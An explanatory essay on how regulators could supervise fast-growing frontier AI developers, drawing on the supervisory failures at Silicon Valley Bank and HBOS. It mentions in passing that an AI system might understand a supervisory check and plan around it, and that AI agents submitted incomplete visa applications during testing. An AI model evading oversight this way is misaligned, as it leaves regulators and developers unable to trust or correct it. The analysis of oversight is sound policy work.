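# How regulators can oversee AI developers whose growth plans raise risk and who report on themselves

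## What it means to supervise an AI developer

Supervision is a form of regulation in which public officials have standing access to a firm's inner workings and use their own judgement to decide how to act on what they learn. It developed in banking, and governments now use versions of it for nuclear power, aviation, and food and drugs. Since at least 2023, researchers have asked whether it would also suit frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. These companies are growing very quickly, and much of what outsiders know about the dangers of their models comes from the companies' own documents.

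### Information and discretion

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, an essay for the research organisation GovAI, Peter Wills describes supervision as the power to gather information without first opening an investigation, combined with discretion over how to respond. Supervisors can read internal documents and risk assessments, sit in on meetings, interview employees at all levels and ask for more data when something looks odd. They are then largely free to choose whether to offer informal advice, require the firm to change a practice, delay a product launch or move to formal enforcement.

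Officials who enforce fixed rules have a narrower job than supervisors. From the start of 2027, New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI, will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. An official enforcing that rule needs to know when the 72 hours began and when the report arrived. A supervisor would also want to know why the incident happened, whether the firm's account leaves anything out, and whether the team that should have caught it has enough people.

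One-off product approval differs from supervision mainly in its timing. A regulator scrutinizes a new medicine mostly before it goes on sale, and a government could treat AI models the same way by licensing each release. But a developer can use a powerful model internally long before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Wills points out that supervisors could learn about unannounced capability gains and monitor how a company uses AI tools itself.

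A supervisor also has access that an outside tester lacks. In November 2026 New York launched a centre at Binghamton University where more than 80 scientists are to help test advanced AI systems, so that the state does not have to rely on companies' own claims. But Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the centre can study only what the companies disclose publicly.

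### Wills's argument, and the condition he attaches

The idea of a supervisory authority for AI is older than Wills's essay. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) proposed safety standards for developers, registration and reporting to give regulators a view of the industry, and an authority that could enforce compliance. Wills adds an argument for choosing supervision over other kinds of regulation, mostly that the technology changes too fast for detailed rules.

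A supervisor with access to a company can ask about models that a legal threshold misses. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives a good example. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. That figure was a rough stand-in for the next generation of models, and no research showed that danger begins there. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that gives better answers when it has more computing time to work on a question. It also released o1-mini, a far smaller version that could beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill.

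Wills also argues that because many of the worst risks were still speculative when he wrote, a government could hold off on rigid rules while it built expertise and watched for warning signs, then tighten its oversight quickly if it had to. Some harm has since occurred. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* describes a small case, in which Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August 2026.

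In Wills's design, a statute would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the company submitted to supervision. Supervisors would start with regular reports on the company's activities, safety measures and test results, and ask for more if something worried them. At first they might do little beyond passing good safety practice from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

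If this regime uses training compute to decide which developers it covers, it will have the same weakness as SB 1047. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead use a property of the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research, and they leave open how strict the duties on covered companies should be. That seems the better choice, since this regime supervises companies anyway. New York's act combines the two approaches. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a "large frontier developer" must both pass 10^26 operations and, with its affiliates, have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

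In his full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills would allow supervision only where no other approach can achieve the regulatory objective, where the objective matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and where supervision could achieve that objective. He holds that frontier AI meets these conditions.

Wills's claim that nothing except supervision would work is open to dispute. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, shares his view that substantive rules are only part of the job, but the tools she reviews include registers of frontier models and autonomous agents, and "regulatory markets", in which private regulators compete under government licence. If such a market could keep developers safe, Wills's own test would rule supervision out. It is easier for him to show that the objective is important enough,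 since he has in mind dangers such as the misuse of models to develop weapons. Whether supervisors could achieve it depends on whether they can tell a safe developer from an unsafe one, and the comparison with banks raises doubts about that.

### What supervision costs

Wills acknowledges several drawbacks of supervision. Supervisors may become too deferential to the companies they oversee, which he treats as a weak form of capture by industry, and the danger grows when those companies can pay far higher salaries than the state. Supervisors' discretion is in tension with the rule of law, because they may use it arbitrarily or with bias. Companies may not know how to comply when so much depends on a supervisor's judgement, and an overzealous supervisor could hold up useful products. The remit may expand until staff have less time for the gravest risks. An office that holds the secrets of several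 developers is also an attractive target for hackers.

He concludes that these problems are not enough to reject the idea. He gives reasons to think they are manageable, but no figures on how well supervisors elsewhere have managed them.

Supervisors of AI developers can borrow methods from bank and nuclear regulators. They can rotate staff between firms at least every five years, require a waiting period before staff take jobs at firms they oversaw, and examine one issue across several firms at once to compare the answers. The waiting period may be the hardest to adopt, because it makes the public job less attractive to the engineers a supervisor needs. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states exchange confidential safety reports over a platform that already exists for financial regulation. That would help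 protect reports in transit, but it would not help much if the supervisor's own office handled them carelessly.

### Growth, self-reports and two ways of being late

A growth strategy is a firm's plan to expand its revenue, users, computing capacity or pace of model releases. It matters to supervisors because controls that are adequate now may become inadequate as the firm grows. A self-report is any statement about a firm's risks, controls or incidents that the firm itself prepares for a regulator or the public. Examples include incident notices and safety frameworks, in which developers say how they will assess severe risks and what they will do at set levels of capability. An honest self-report can still mislead, because the firm usually decides what to count.

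A developer might triple the number of AI agents working on its own code within a year while keeping its monitoring team at twelve people. Its quarterly reports to the supervisor give the number of incidents the team has logged, which stays flat because the team has time to read only a shrinking share of what the agents do. By the time the supervisor asks about that share, most of the company's engineering depends on the agents, and cutting back their permissions would halt it. This is late recognition, in which the supervisor sees a serious weakness only when nobody can correct it without major disruption.

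Suppose 400 employees at a developer can copy the weights of its best model, the numbers a thief would need to run it. An examiner notices in March and writes to the company, which promises a fix by June. In June the company asks for three more months because of a launch, and the supervisor agrees. In August somebody copies the weights and sells them. This is late action, because the supervisor saw the weakness in time but did not compel the company to fix it before the theft.

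These two hypothetical cases call for different remedies. The supervisor would have discovered the unread logs if it had asked better questions and had better data. In the case of the copied weights, it had all the data it needed but lacked the will or the power to insist on a fix. Supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, were late both in finding problems and in insisting that the bank fix them.

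### Why people compare AI developers with banks

Frontier AI developers, like the largest banks, are few in number. This matters because intensive supervision is expensive, and a government can afford it only for a handful of firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of US companies at the frontier at five to ten; in 2014 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervised eight bank holding companies most intensively. Both industries also change so quickly that a firm can get into serious trouble between two annual inspections. Both are hard to understand from outside. Large banks are among the most opaque organisations, and even AI developers themselves do not fully understand how their models work.

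The Federal Reserve supervised each of the eight companies continuously, with a team of 15 to 20 people who worked on no other. Such a team spends most of its time reading the reports that a large bank sends it daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly. It also meets regularly with people at the bank, from directors to specialists, and occasionally examines one subject in depth. It mostly assesses how the bank manages risk and does not manage the risk itself. It checks the underlying data when a question is especially important or a summary looks wrong. A team supervising an AI developer this way would begin by examining how the developer decides that a model is safe to use, and might rerun a safety test only when the result was surprising.

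The supervisory team needs enough people who stay on it long enough to know the company, but they don't have to be based there. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants, while British bank supervisors mostly have no permanent desk at the bank. AI is probably closer to banking in this respect.

New York has taken the comparison with finance almost literally. Its act, published by the New York State Senate, places the office that implements the law inside the Department of Financial Services, under the superintendent who also oversees financial firms. The department's acting superintendent, Kaitlin Asrow, presented this as an extension of its existing work, according to GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI*. But the office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026, as Spangler reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first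 full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026).

### Where the comparison fails

Banks and their supervisors disagree about a lot, but they have agreed on ways to measure risk. The best known is the capital ratio, which is a bank's capital (roughly, what its owners would keep after it paid its debts) divided by its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. A bank with $8 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 8 per cent. If the ratio falls below the required level, the supervisor does not have to persuade the bank that there is a problem.

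AI has nothing like this. Developers publish plenty of scores for what a model can do, but experts have not agreed on a measure of how likely a company is to cause serious harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan say there is "considerable uncertainty and disagreement" about how to identify and measure the risks.

The lack of a measure supports the case for supervision to a point, since a legislature can hardly write a sensible numerical rule about something nobody knows how to measure, and so has to rely on judgement. But the best reason to doubt that supervision can do what Wills asks of it is that the lack of a measure also weakens the supervisor, who may have to order a delay based on an opinion, while the company has its own opinion, more data and better-paid experts.

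*Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control of frontier AI, identifies national borders as a weak point in oversight by contract. It concedes that a laboratory facing an order to stop could withdraw, restructure, or move the work to a jurisdiction the contract does not reach. A supervisor whose powers end at the border would have much the same problem. Banks cross borders too, but their supervisors have shared international standards. The paper proposes that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers make supervision a condition of funding, insurance and computing power, which might keep a company from escaping oversight where the law could not.

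An AI system may also be able to understand a supervisory check and plan around it. Bank supervisors face this difficulty only in part, because a bank's employees can do the same but its loans cannot.

### Who oversees frontier developers in December 2026

In the United States, the states have moved first on AI regulation, and Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, as Keith (2026) noted in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have barred states from adding certain duties. In November, one of its two sponsors released an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she may go ahead without her Republican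 co-sponsor, and Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January.

The White House has preferred voluntary commitments. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes an accord that six companies signed in September, promising internal controls and outside audits. It also describes the "Super Intelligence Force" ("super intelligence" is now the administration's term for AI), which President Trump created in October to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the Force. According to MeriTalk, it is considering mandatory incident reporting. In early December, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reported that the companies had committed to set up their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, with an independent oversight committee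 to meet by 31 January 2027.

A body can have authority over developers without supervising them in Wills's sense. The main duties that National Law Review lists under New York's act are to publish or file documents, which gives regulators less access than a right to sit in on companies' meetings would. The law firm Davis Polk explains that the state's attorney general shares enforcement with the new office. For California, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) names the emergency-services office as the responsible body. The EU entry is based on the AI Act's Article 55, which LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* discusses. The British entry is based on a bill anticipated in Oxford Martin School's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*.

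| Jurisdiction | Authority | State of the law |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Office of the European Commission | AI Act in force, with duties for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| California | Office of Emergency Services | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
| New York | Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, within the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | RAISE Act, in effect from 1 January 2027; registration already open |
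| Illinois | State government | SB 315, in effect from the start of 2027 |
| United States (federal) | Super Intelligence Force, for coordination | No comprehensive statute; FRONTIER Act under revision; White House accord voluntary |
| United Kingdom | No statutory supervisor for frontier developers | No frontier AI act; the government was developing a bill in December 2024 |

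## How supervisors came to see risk too late at two fast-growing banks

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits mainly from technology and life-science companies and put much of the money into long-term bonds. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and on 10 March 2023 California's bank regulator closed it. The following month the Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal supervisor, published a review of what had gone wrong, in which it strongly criticized its own staff. Examiners' reports and ratings are normally secret, so the review gives outsiders a rare view of what supervisors knew about a failing firm and when.

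### How the bank failed

Most of the bank's customers kept far more in their accounts than government insurance would cover. *Failure of SVB Oversight* (Rosengren and Comati, 2026) reports that 94 per cent of deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022. Customers with uninsured deposits have good reason to withdraw their money at the first doubt about a bank.

The bonds were a problem because fixed-rate bonds lose value when interest rates rise. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5 per cent a year sells for about $80 per $100 of face value once new bonds pay 4 per cent. A bank that can hold the bond for ten years still gets its $100 back, but if its depositors want their money now, it has to sell the bond at a loss.

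In 2022 interest rates rose quickly, the technology sector slowed, and Silicon Valley Bank's deposits began to shrink. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion of new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the day after, for a total of about 85 per cent of the bank's deposits. By comparison, Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, lost $19 billion over 16 days.

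### What went wrong inside the bank

The Federal Reserve blamed the bank's directors and senior managers first. Through 2022 the managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and returns on the bank's shares, with no measure of risk. Protection against rising interest rates costs money immediately, so the managers had a reason to go without it. The bank removed some of its hedges, which were contracts that would have gained value as rates rose. The Federal Reserve said only that the pay scheme may have encouraged excessive risk-taking. That caution seems fair, since nobody knows what the managers would have done under different pay terms.

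The board learned about the danger late. In July 2022 the bank became subject to stricter standards for large banks, and from then on it repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would have enough cash if many depositors left at once. Managers' updates did not properly draw the directors' attention to liquidity until November. The directors also put short-term profit ahead of risk management and often treated supervisors' findings as a compliance exercise. One of them told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth.

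The bank also had a limit on its long-term exposure to interest rates, which it had breached on and off since 2017. Measures of this exposure compare how long the bank's money is locked into bonds with how long depositors are likely to leave their money in the bank. If managers assume that depositors will stay longer, the measured risk falls even though the bank owns the same bonds. In April 2022 the managers dealt with a breach by changing their assumptions about deposits instead of reducing the risk. They later switched to milder assumptions in the liquidity stress tests too.

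An AI developer could do something similar by rewriting a safety test after a model crosses a level in the developer's safety framework. A supervisor who received only the new result could not detect the change. Whenever a firm changes a method soon after a bad result, it would be sensible for supervisors to ask for the result under the old method too.

### Why the supervisors were slow

US examiners score a bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) overall and on six subjects, which include management, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Silicon Valley Bank received the same scores in five successive reports from March 2017 to May 2021, with a 1 for liquidity and a 2 (satisfactory) for everything else. Its first downgrade came in August 2022, about seven months before it failed.

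Examiners recognized some of the risks late. One of their usual measures of liquidity was the ratio of core deposits to total assets. Core deposits exclude large time deposits and money that comes through brokers, but they include big uninsured business accounts, so the bank appeared to have very stable funding. Examiners also did not regard interest-rate risk as material until late 2022. In 2020 and 2021 they noted weaknesses in how the bank managed this risk, but only as advice, and they issued no formal finding on it until November 2022.

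Supervisors also gave the bank less attention as it grew. The hours scheduled for supervising it fell by more than 40 per cent between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic. In March 2021 the Federal Reserve replaced the eight-person supervisory team with a new one of about 20. The new team's first assessment came out in May 2021 but relied on examination work from the previous autumn, and the bank, which was tripling in size, could have changed a lot since then.

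Once the larger team started work, it found many problems, but supervisors acted on them too late. The team issued six findings on liquidity in November 2021 and three on governance and risk management in May 2022. When the bank failed, it had 31 open findings on safety and soundness, about three times as many as its peers.

The old rating made it harder to act. In November 2021 the examiners thought the weaknesses in liquidity management were fundamental. But the bank had received a satisfactory rating that July, and staff questioned whether they could reasonably change it so soon. The new team had also inherited the view that the bank was well managed. Anyone who wanted to downgrade it had to show either that the earlier examiners had been wrong or that the bank had deteriorated very fast.

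The Federal Reserve was slow to act because it made decisions by consensus. Its San Francisco branch had formal authority over the bank's ratings, but in practice its examiners sought agreement from headquarters staff in Washington and needed headquarters' approval for any enforcement action against a bank of this size. Staff also told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before criticising one. No written policy required this. The reviewers attributed it to a change of attitude among senior leaders in the same years that Congress and the Federal Reserve raised the size at which stricter standards applied. In 2021 staff told the bank to expect an enforcement action over its information technology, then dropped the matter because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

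The Federal Reserve later started work on another informal enforcement action, a memorandum of understanding in which the bank would have agreed to correct a list of weaknesses. Staff spent more than seven months preparing it, and the bank failed before they delivered it. Meanwhile, the shortfalls in the bank's stress tests had broken a liquidity regulation. Supervisors should have demanded an immediate remedy, but like the bank they treated the shortfall as an "operational" matter. In mid-February 2023, less than four weeks before the bank failed, staff briefed the Federal Reserve's governors and named Silicon Valley Bank as an example of a large bank with significant safety and soundness risks.

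### Whether 2022 was already too late

Rosengren and Comati, of MIT's Golub Center for Finance and Policy, think most accounts of the failure focus too much on the bank's final year. They say the bank had been taking the same risk since it became a regional bank in 2008. They think the deeper fault is that US supervisors act forcefully when a bank loses money rather than when it takes the risk.

The paper's best evidence is the bank's balance sheet over time. In 2009 the bank had assets of $12.8 billion but only $4.5 billion in loans, and $6.3 billion of its funding came from accounts that paid no interest and were largely uninsured. By 2012 its assets had reached $22.8 billion, and securities made up 55 per cent of them. Its share of uninsured deposits stayed close to the 99th percentile among banks with assets between $10 billion and $250 billion for the ten years before it failed. The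 bank became much larger but ran the same kinds of risk as before.

Rosengren and Comati also point to moments when supervisors could have intervened. In 2014 the bank moved $5.4 billion of securities into an accounting category called "held to maturity". A bank that commits to keeping a bond until it matures can continue to record it at roughly the price it paid, and any fall in the market price appears only in a footnote. But selling some of these bonds early forces the bank to revalue the rest, so they are of little use as a source of cash. By the time the bank failed, about 80 per cent of its securities were in this category. Rosengren and Comati find it hard to see how a bank with such a portfolio, and with depositors so likely to run, could deserve the top score for liquidity.

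Another chance came in 2021, when the bank asked for permission to buy Boston Private, which also had many large uninsured deposits. The Federal Reserve's governors approved the purchase that June. Rosengren and Comati think the governors should have made their approval conditional on a thorough liquidity stress test.

Some of their evidence is weaker. They report that after July 2020 the bank's shares moved roughly twice as much as before for a given movement in technology shares, and they see this as an early signal that supervisors missed. But they found the date by looking back over 13 years of prices, which nobody could have done in 2020. The period after that date also includes both the start-up boom of 2021 and the slump that followed. The figures on deposits and securities are more persuasive, because the bank was reporting them to regulators all along. Credit-rating agencies and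 standard models of default did no better than the supervisors, which suggests that the Federal Reserve is not alone in waiting for losses.

The closing chapter of the Federal Reserve's own 2023 review gives their argument some support, because it summarises what earlier reviews found. A 2009 draft report for the New York Fed criticised supervisors for recognising risks without acting on them, for examining banks' risk processes instead of the risks themselves, and for deferring to banks in profitable periods. In 2011 the Federal Reserve's inspector general looked at 35 failed banks and found that many examiners had identified the main risks but not acted in time. If reviewers found the same faults in 2009, 2011 and 2023, a few hesitant examiners in San Francisco can't be the whole explanation.

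The two readings lead to different reforms. If the main fault was slowness, the Federal Reserve should make it easier to downgrade a bank and move to enforcement. It could settle who has the final say on a rating, examine fast-growing banks before they enter a stricter supervisory group, and give priority to serious findings that have long been open. The Federal Reserve raises all of these as ideas to consider.

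If Rosengren and Comati are right, those changes would have helped only a little. They might have moved the downgrade from August 2022 to late 2021, when the bank had already bought most of its bonds. To make a real difference, supervisors would have had to press the bank years earlier, when it could have changed course without large losses, to find more insured depositors, lend to other industries and hold shorter-term bonds.

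This is much harder for a supervisor, who would have had no losses to point to, only a scenario in which interest rates rose sharply. The bank would have replied that it was more profitable than most of its peers. In 2015 its chief executive, Greg Becker, had already assured the Senate Banking Committee that the bank's business model had a low risk profile. The Federal Reserve goes part of the way towards this kind of supervision by suggesting that fast-growing banks might have to hold more capital or liquid assets, or accept limits on their activities. It also suggests "pre-mortems", in which examiners imagine unusual events that could bring down a particular bank and work out how that would happen.

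The Federal Reserve is right that supervisors acted late in the final 18 months, since the 31 open findings and the undelivered memorandum are hard to explain any other way. Rosengren and Comati are more convincing on whether faster action in those months would have saved the bank, because by mid-2022 any large bond sale meant a large loss. Their argument also matters more for AI developers. A supervisor who waits for losses before acting is relying on the first loss being small enough to learn from, and with the most capable AI models it might not be.

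### HBOS, where the supervisor trusted the managers

The British bank HBOS is an older case. Its supervisor, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), had identified several of the main risks more than four years before the bank failed. The Halifax and Bank of Scotland merged to form HBOS in 2001. On 1 October 2008, HBOS needed emergency funding from the central bank, two weeks after it had announced that Lloyds TSB would take it over. The FSA began a review of the failure, and its successors, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published it, according to the Bank of England's *Publication of the PRA and FCA review into the failure of HBOS* (2015).

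The FCA and PRA's *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015) places ultimate responsibility for the bank's failure on its board. HBOS aimed for a return on equity of around 20 per cent and a 15 to 20 per cent share of every important market it was in, but its strategy did not clearly state how much risk it was prepared to take to meet these targets. Its lending grew by 10 per cent a year while customers' deposits grew by 5 per cent, so it borrowed more from financial markets, where lenders can withdraw their money quickly. This borrowing rose from £187 billion at the end of 2004 to £282 billion at the end of 2007.

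HBOS's directors knew that the bank relied too much on such borrowing, but they saw a shortage of funds mainly as a possible limit on further growth. Of the twelve non-executive directors who served between 2005 and 2008, only one had a background in banking, and he joined in May 2007. From 2008 to 2011 HBOS recognised £52.6 billion of losses on its loans and securities, mostly from its corporate and international divisions.

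The FSA's early response was fairly strong. According to the review, the FSA told HBOS in January 2004 that its ambitious growth was putting it out of line with its peers. The FSA asked for better controls on commercial property lending and a detailed funding plan. It also raised HBOS's required capital ratio from 9 to 9.5 per cent and commissioned the accounting firm PwC to examine the bank's risk management. PwC concluded that the systems were generally working well. In December 2004 the FSA removed the extra capital requirement, and it stopped treating funding as a priority.

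A year later the FSA started to sort large firms by the quality of their controls and how open they were with supervisors. Firms that did well on both could receive what it called a "regulatory dividend": supervisors would rely more on the firms' managers and apply less rigorous standards to some matters. HBOS was one of 14 firms, out of 34, in the top group. In mid-2006 the FSA cut the number of issues it was formally tracking at HBOS from 20 to eight. It discussed most of the others at routine meetings, without deadlines, and some of these issues reappeared in 2008 in much the same form as in 2004.

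HBOS got this reputation partly by talking to its supervisors often. The FSA held more than 400 scheduled meetings with it between 2005 and 2008, against an average of 204 at comparable banks. The FSA tested little of what HBOS's managers told it. In March 2005 a senior risk specialist at the bank, identified as Dr Smith, told the FSA that senior managers gave little weight to improving risk management in the business lines. The supervisors noted that she had been an unsuccessful candidate for group risk director and that this might explain why she was so negative. They seem to have taken her concerns seriously, but they did no significant investigation.

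The FSA had the equivalent of 5.5 to seven supervisors working on HBOS, and they changed often. Only two of the seven people on the wider team in June 2006 were still there at the end of April 2007. Senior officials did not think it was their job to criticise a bank's business model, in case the FSA looked like a "shadow director", and politicians wanted it to regulate with a light touch. The FCA and PRA concluded that a more sceptical team might have considered restricting HBOS's growth, but it would have needed more people, more experience and support from the FSA's leaders.

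*An accident waiting to happen*, a UK parliamentary commission's report, similarly found that regulators had briefly identified the key shortcomings (poor control of lending and too much reliance on outside funding) but had then turned their attention to the processes of risk management. Rosengren and Comati make the same complaint about Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors. A firm can follow its procedures carefully and still be doing something dangerous, so supervisors of AI developers could easily repeat the mistake if they examined only how a developer decides that a model is safe.

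### Warning signs, and what two failures cannot show

People study these two banks because they failed, which limits what anyone can learn from them. Other banks grew quickly and survived, and some presumably also had ambitious targets, passive boards and many unresolved supervisory findings. Rosengren and Comati's figures include survivors with similar exposures. At the end of 2022, Deutsche Bank Trust Company Americas had an even larger share of uninsured deposits than Silicon Valley Bank, and Charles Schwab Premier Bank had 61 per cent of its assets in held-to-maturity securities, against 44 per cent at Silicon Valley Bank. Both were still operating three years later.

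Silicon Valley Bank was unusual in combining the two exposures. A supervisor who had acted on either figure alone would also have intervened at banks that survived. Two failures can show in detail how supervisors were late, but they can't prove that earlier intervention would have saved either bank. They also can't show how often fast growth ends in failure or how often a warning sign is a false alarm, which takes statistical studies that include the surviving banks.

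All the signs in the table were visible at the time, but investigators picked them out from many others after they knew the outcome.

| Bank | Warning sign | When it was visible | What supervisors did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank | Very high share of uninsured deposits | Throughout the decade before the failure | Rated liquidity "strong" until 2022 |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Breaches of its own limit on interest-rate risk | On and off from 2017 | Gave advice; issued no formal finding until November 2022 |
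| Silicon Valley Bank | Assets tripled | 2019 to 2021 | Cut supervision hours until 2020; set up a larger team in March 2021 |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Fundamental weaknesses in liquidity management | November 2021 | Issued six findings; kept the liquidity rating satisfactory |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Failed liquidity stress tests | From July 2022 | Treated the shortfall as "operational" |
| Silicon Valley Bank | $49 billion of net client outflows | During 2022 | Downgraded the bank in August; prepared an enforcement action but never delivered it |
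| HBOS | Growth out of line with peers; doubts about property lending and funding | January 2004 | Raised required capital, then reversed this in December 2004 |
| HBOS | A risk specialist's warning about senior managers | March 2005 | Continued to question the risk function; no significant investigation |
| HBOS | Weak controls in the fast-growing international division | By December 2004 | Visited Ireland and Australia; stopped formal tracking in June 2006 |
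| HBOS | A growing number of control failures | February 2007 | Told the bank of its concern; relied on the bank's own reviews |
| HBOS | Heavy reliance on market funding as markets tightened | August 2007 | Monitored funding weekly, then daily; did not focus on possible failure until March 2008 |

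## Judging what a growth plan does to risk

Before supervisors press a firm to slow down, they need to know roughly how often fast growth leads to trouble. Economists have studied this in banking, using data on both surviving and failed banks.

### What happened to banks that grew quickly

In *Why Does Fast Loan Growth Predict Poor Performance for Banks?* (2018), Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz ranked listed US banks by their loan growth over three years and tracked them for the next three. Between 1973 and 2014, shares in the fastest-growing quarter of banks did significantly worse than shares in the slowest-growing quarter, and mergers did not explain the gap. The fast growers also later earned less on their assets and set aside more money for bad loans.

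The three economists think bankers, analysts and investors were too optimistic about the loans made in the growth years. If investors had seen the risk, they would have paid less for the shares at the start, and the later returns would have looked normal. A high share price is therefore poor evidence that a growth plan is safe.

Foos, Norden and Weber found a similar pattern across more countries in *Loan Growth and Riskiness of Banks* (2010), which used data on more than 16,000 banks in the United States and 15 other countries from 1997 to 2007. They compared each bank's loan growth with that of the typical bank in its country in the same year. Banks that grew unusually fast set aside more for loan losses over the next three years, and their capital ratios fell.

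These are averages, and they describe disappointing results more often than collapse. Suppose 4 of 100 banks fail, and 3 of those 4 were among the 25 that grew fastest. A supervisor who had restrained all 25 would have been wrong about the 22 that did not fail.

The method does not carry over to AI. Bad loans appear in a bank's accounts within a few years, so researchers can count them, but nobody has a comparable record of the harm AI developers cause. Only a handful of frontier developers exist, and all of them are growing faster than almost any bank ever has, so a supervisor would learn very little from ranking them by growth. The banking studies are a good reason to look closely at a developer's plan, but the supervisor has to work out from the plan itself whether the firm's controls will keep up with its growth.

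### Getting both versions of the plan

A supervisor should ask for both the plan the firm shows investors and the one its directors approved. Investors mostly want to know about revenue and computing capacity. The directors' version ought to include staffing, release dates and the time allowed for testing. If a developer has told investors to expect four major models next year but its board has approved only enough testing staff for two, the supervisor has found a problem before the developer trains the models.

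Much of the growth plan that Anthropic presents to investors is public. On 26 October 2026 the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US law requires before a company first sells shares to the public. OpenAI has not listed its shares, so outsiders depend on leaks, and these conflict. A source told Reuters in October that OpenAI had reported annualised revenue of $50 billion to investors and projected $70 billion by the end of the year, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Yet Axios, in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), had already put annualised revenue near $70 billion in late September. A supervisor could resolve the discrepancy by asking OpenAI for the slides it showed investors.

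Even after a company files publicly, it may not disclose important numbers until later. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) traced the table of Anthropic's contractual obligations through the drafts that the company had sent confidentially to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, since June. The table was blank in the first draft, in five confidential amendments and in the public filing. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) lists two of the totals that the press produced in the meantime, at least $518 billion over a decade (Reuters) and up to $807 billion (MarketWatch). On 2 November Anthropic gave a total of $895.4 billion, which excluded another $150 billion to $175 billion that it might have to pay under arrangements with no fixed price.

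A prospectus is also written for investors rather than safety supervisors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticizes the filing for including little about the risks to everyone else. Companies going public routinely list everything that might go wrong, so when Anthropic warns that something "may" happen, it is admitting only that the thing is possible.

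The supervisor should also compare the plan with what the firm's leaders say in public. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly. Two months later the company's commitments had reached $900.9 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The two may be consistent, since computers also serve existing customers. But a supervisor would want to know how much of the new capacity Anthropic intends for training, and whether its directors have approved any plan that includes a slower pace. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does.

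### Listing what has to go right

The next step is to list the plan's assumptions and ask what the firm would do if each one failed. Anthropic, for example, needs its customers to keep using more of Claude, its AI model. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026) reports that around 80 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage, many of whom can cut their spending at any time. If they do, Anthropic will still owe much of its computing bill. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that slower growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default under its financing agreements.

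Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate. It has $70.7 billion of commitments falling due in the year to September 2027. If revenue stopped growing, these payments would exceed the year's revenue by about $2.7 billion, and Anthropic would have to draw on its savings.

A missed revenue forecast matters to a supervisor mainly because the developer might respond by releasing its next model sooner, or by being slower to cut off customers who break its rules. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be violating its policies or commercial terms. The company expects the share to fall as enforcement improves. A supervisor could reasonably ask for the figure every quarter, since a firm short of money would be tempted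 to let it rise.

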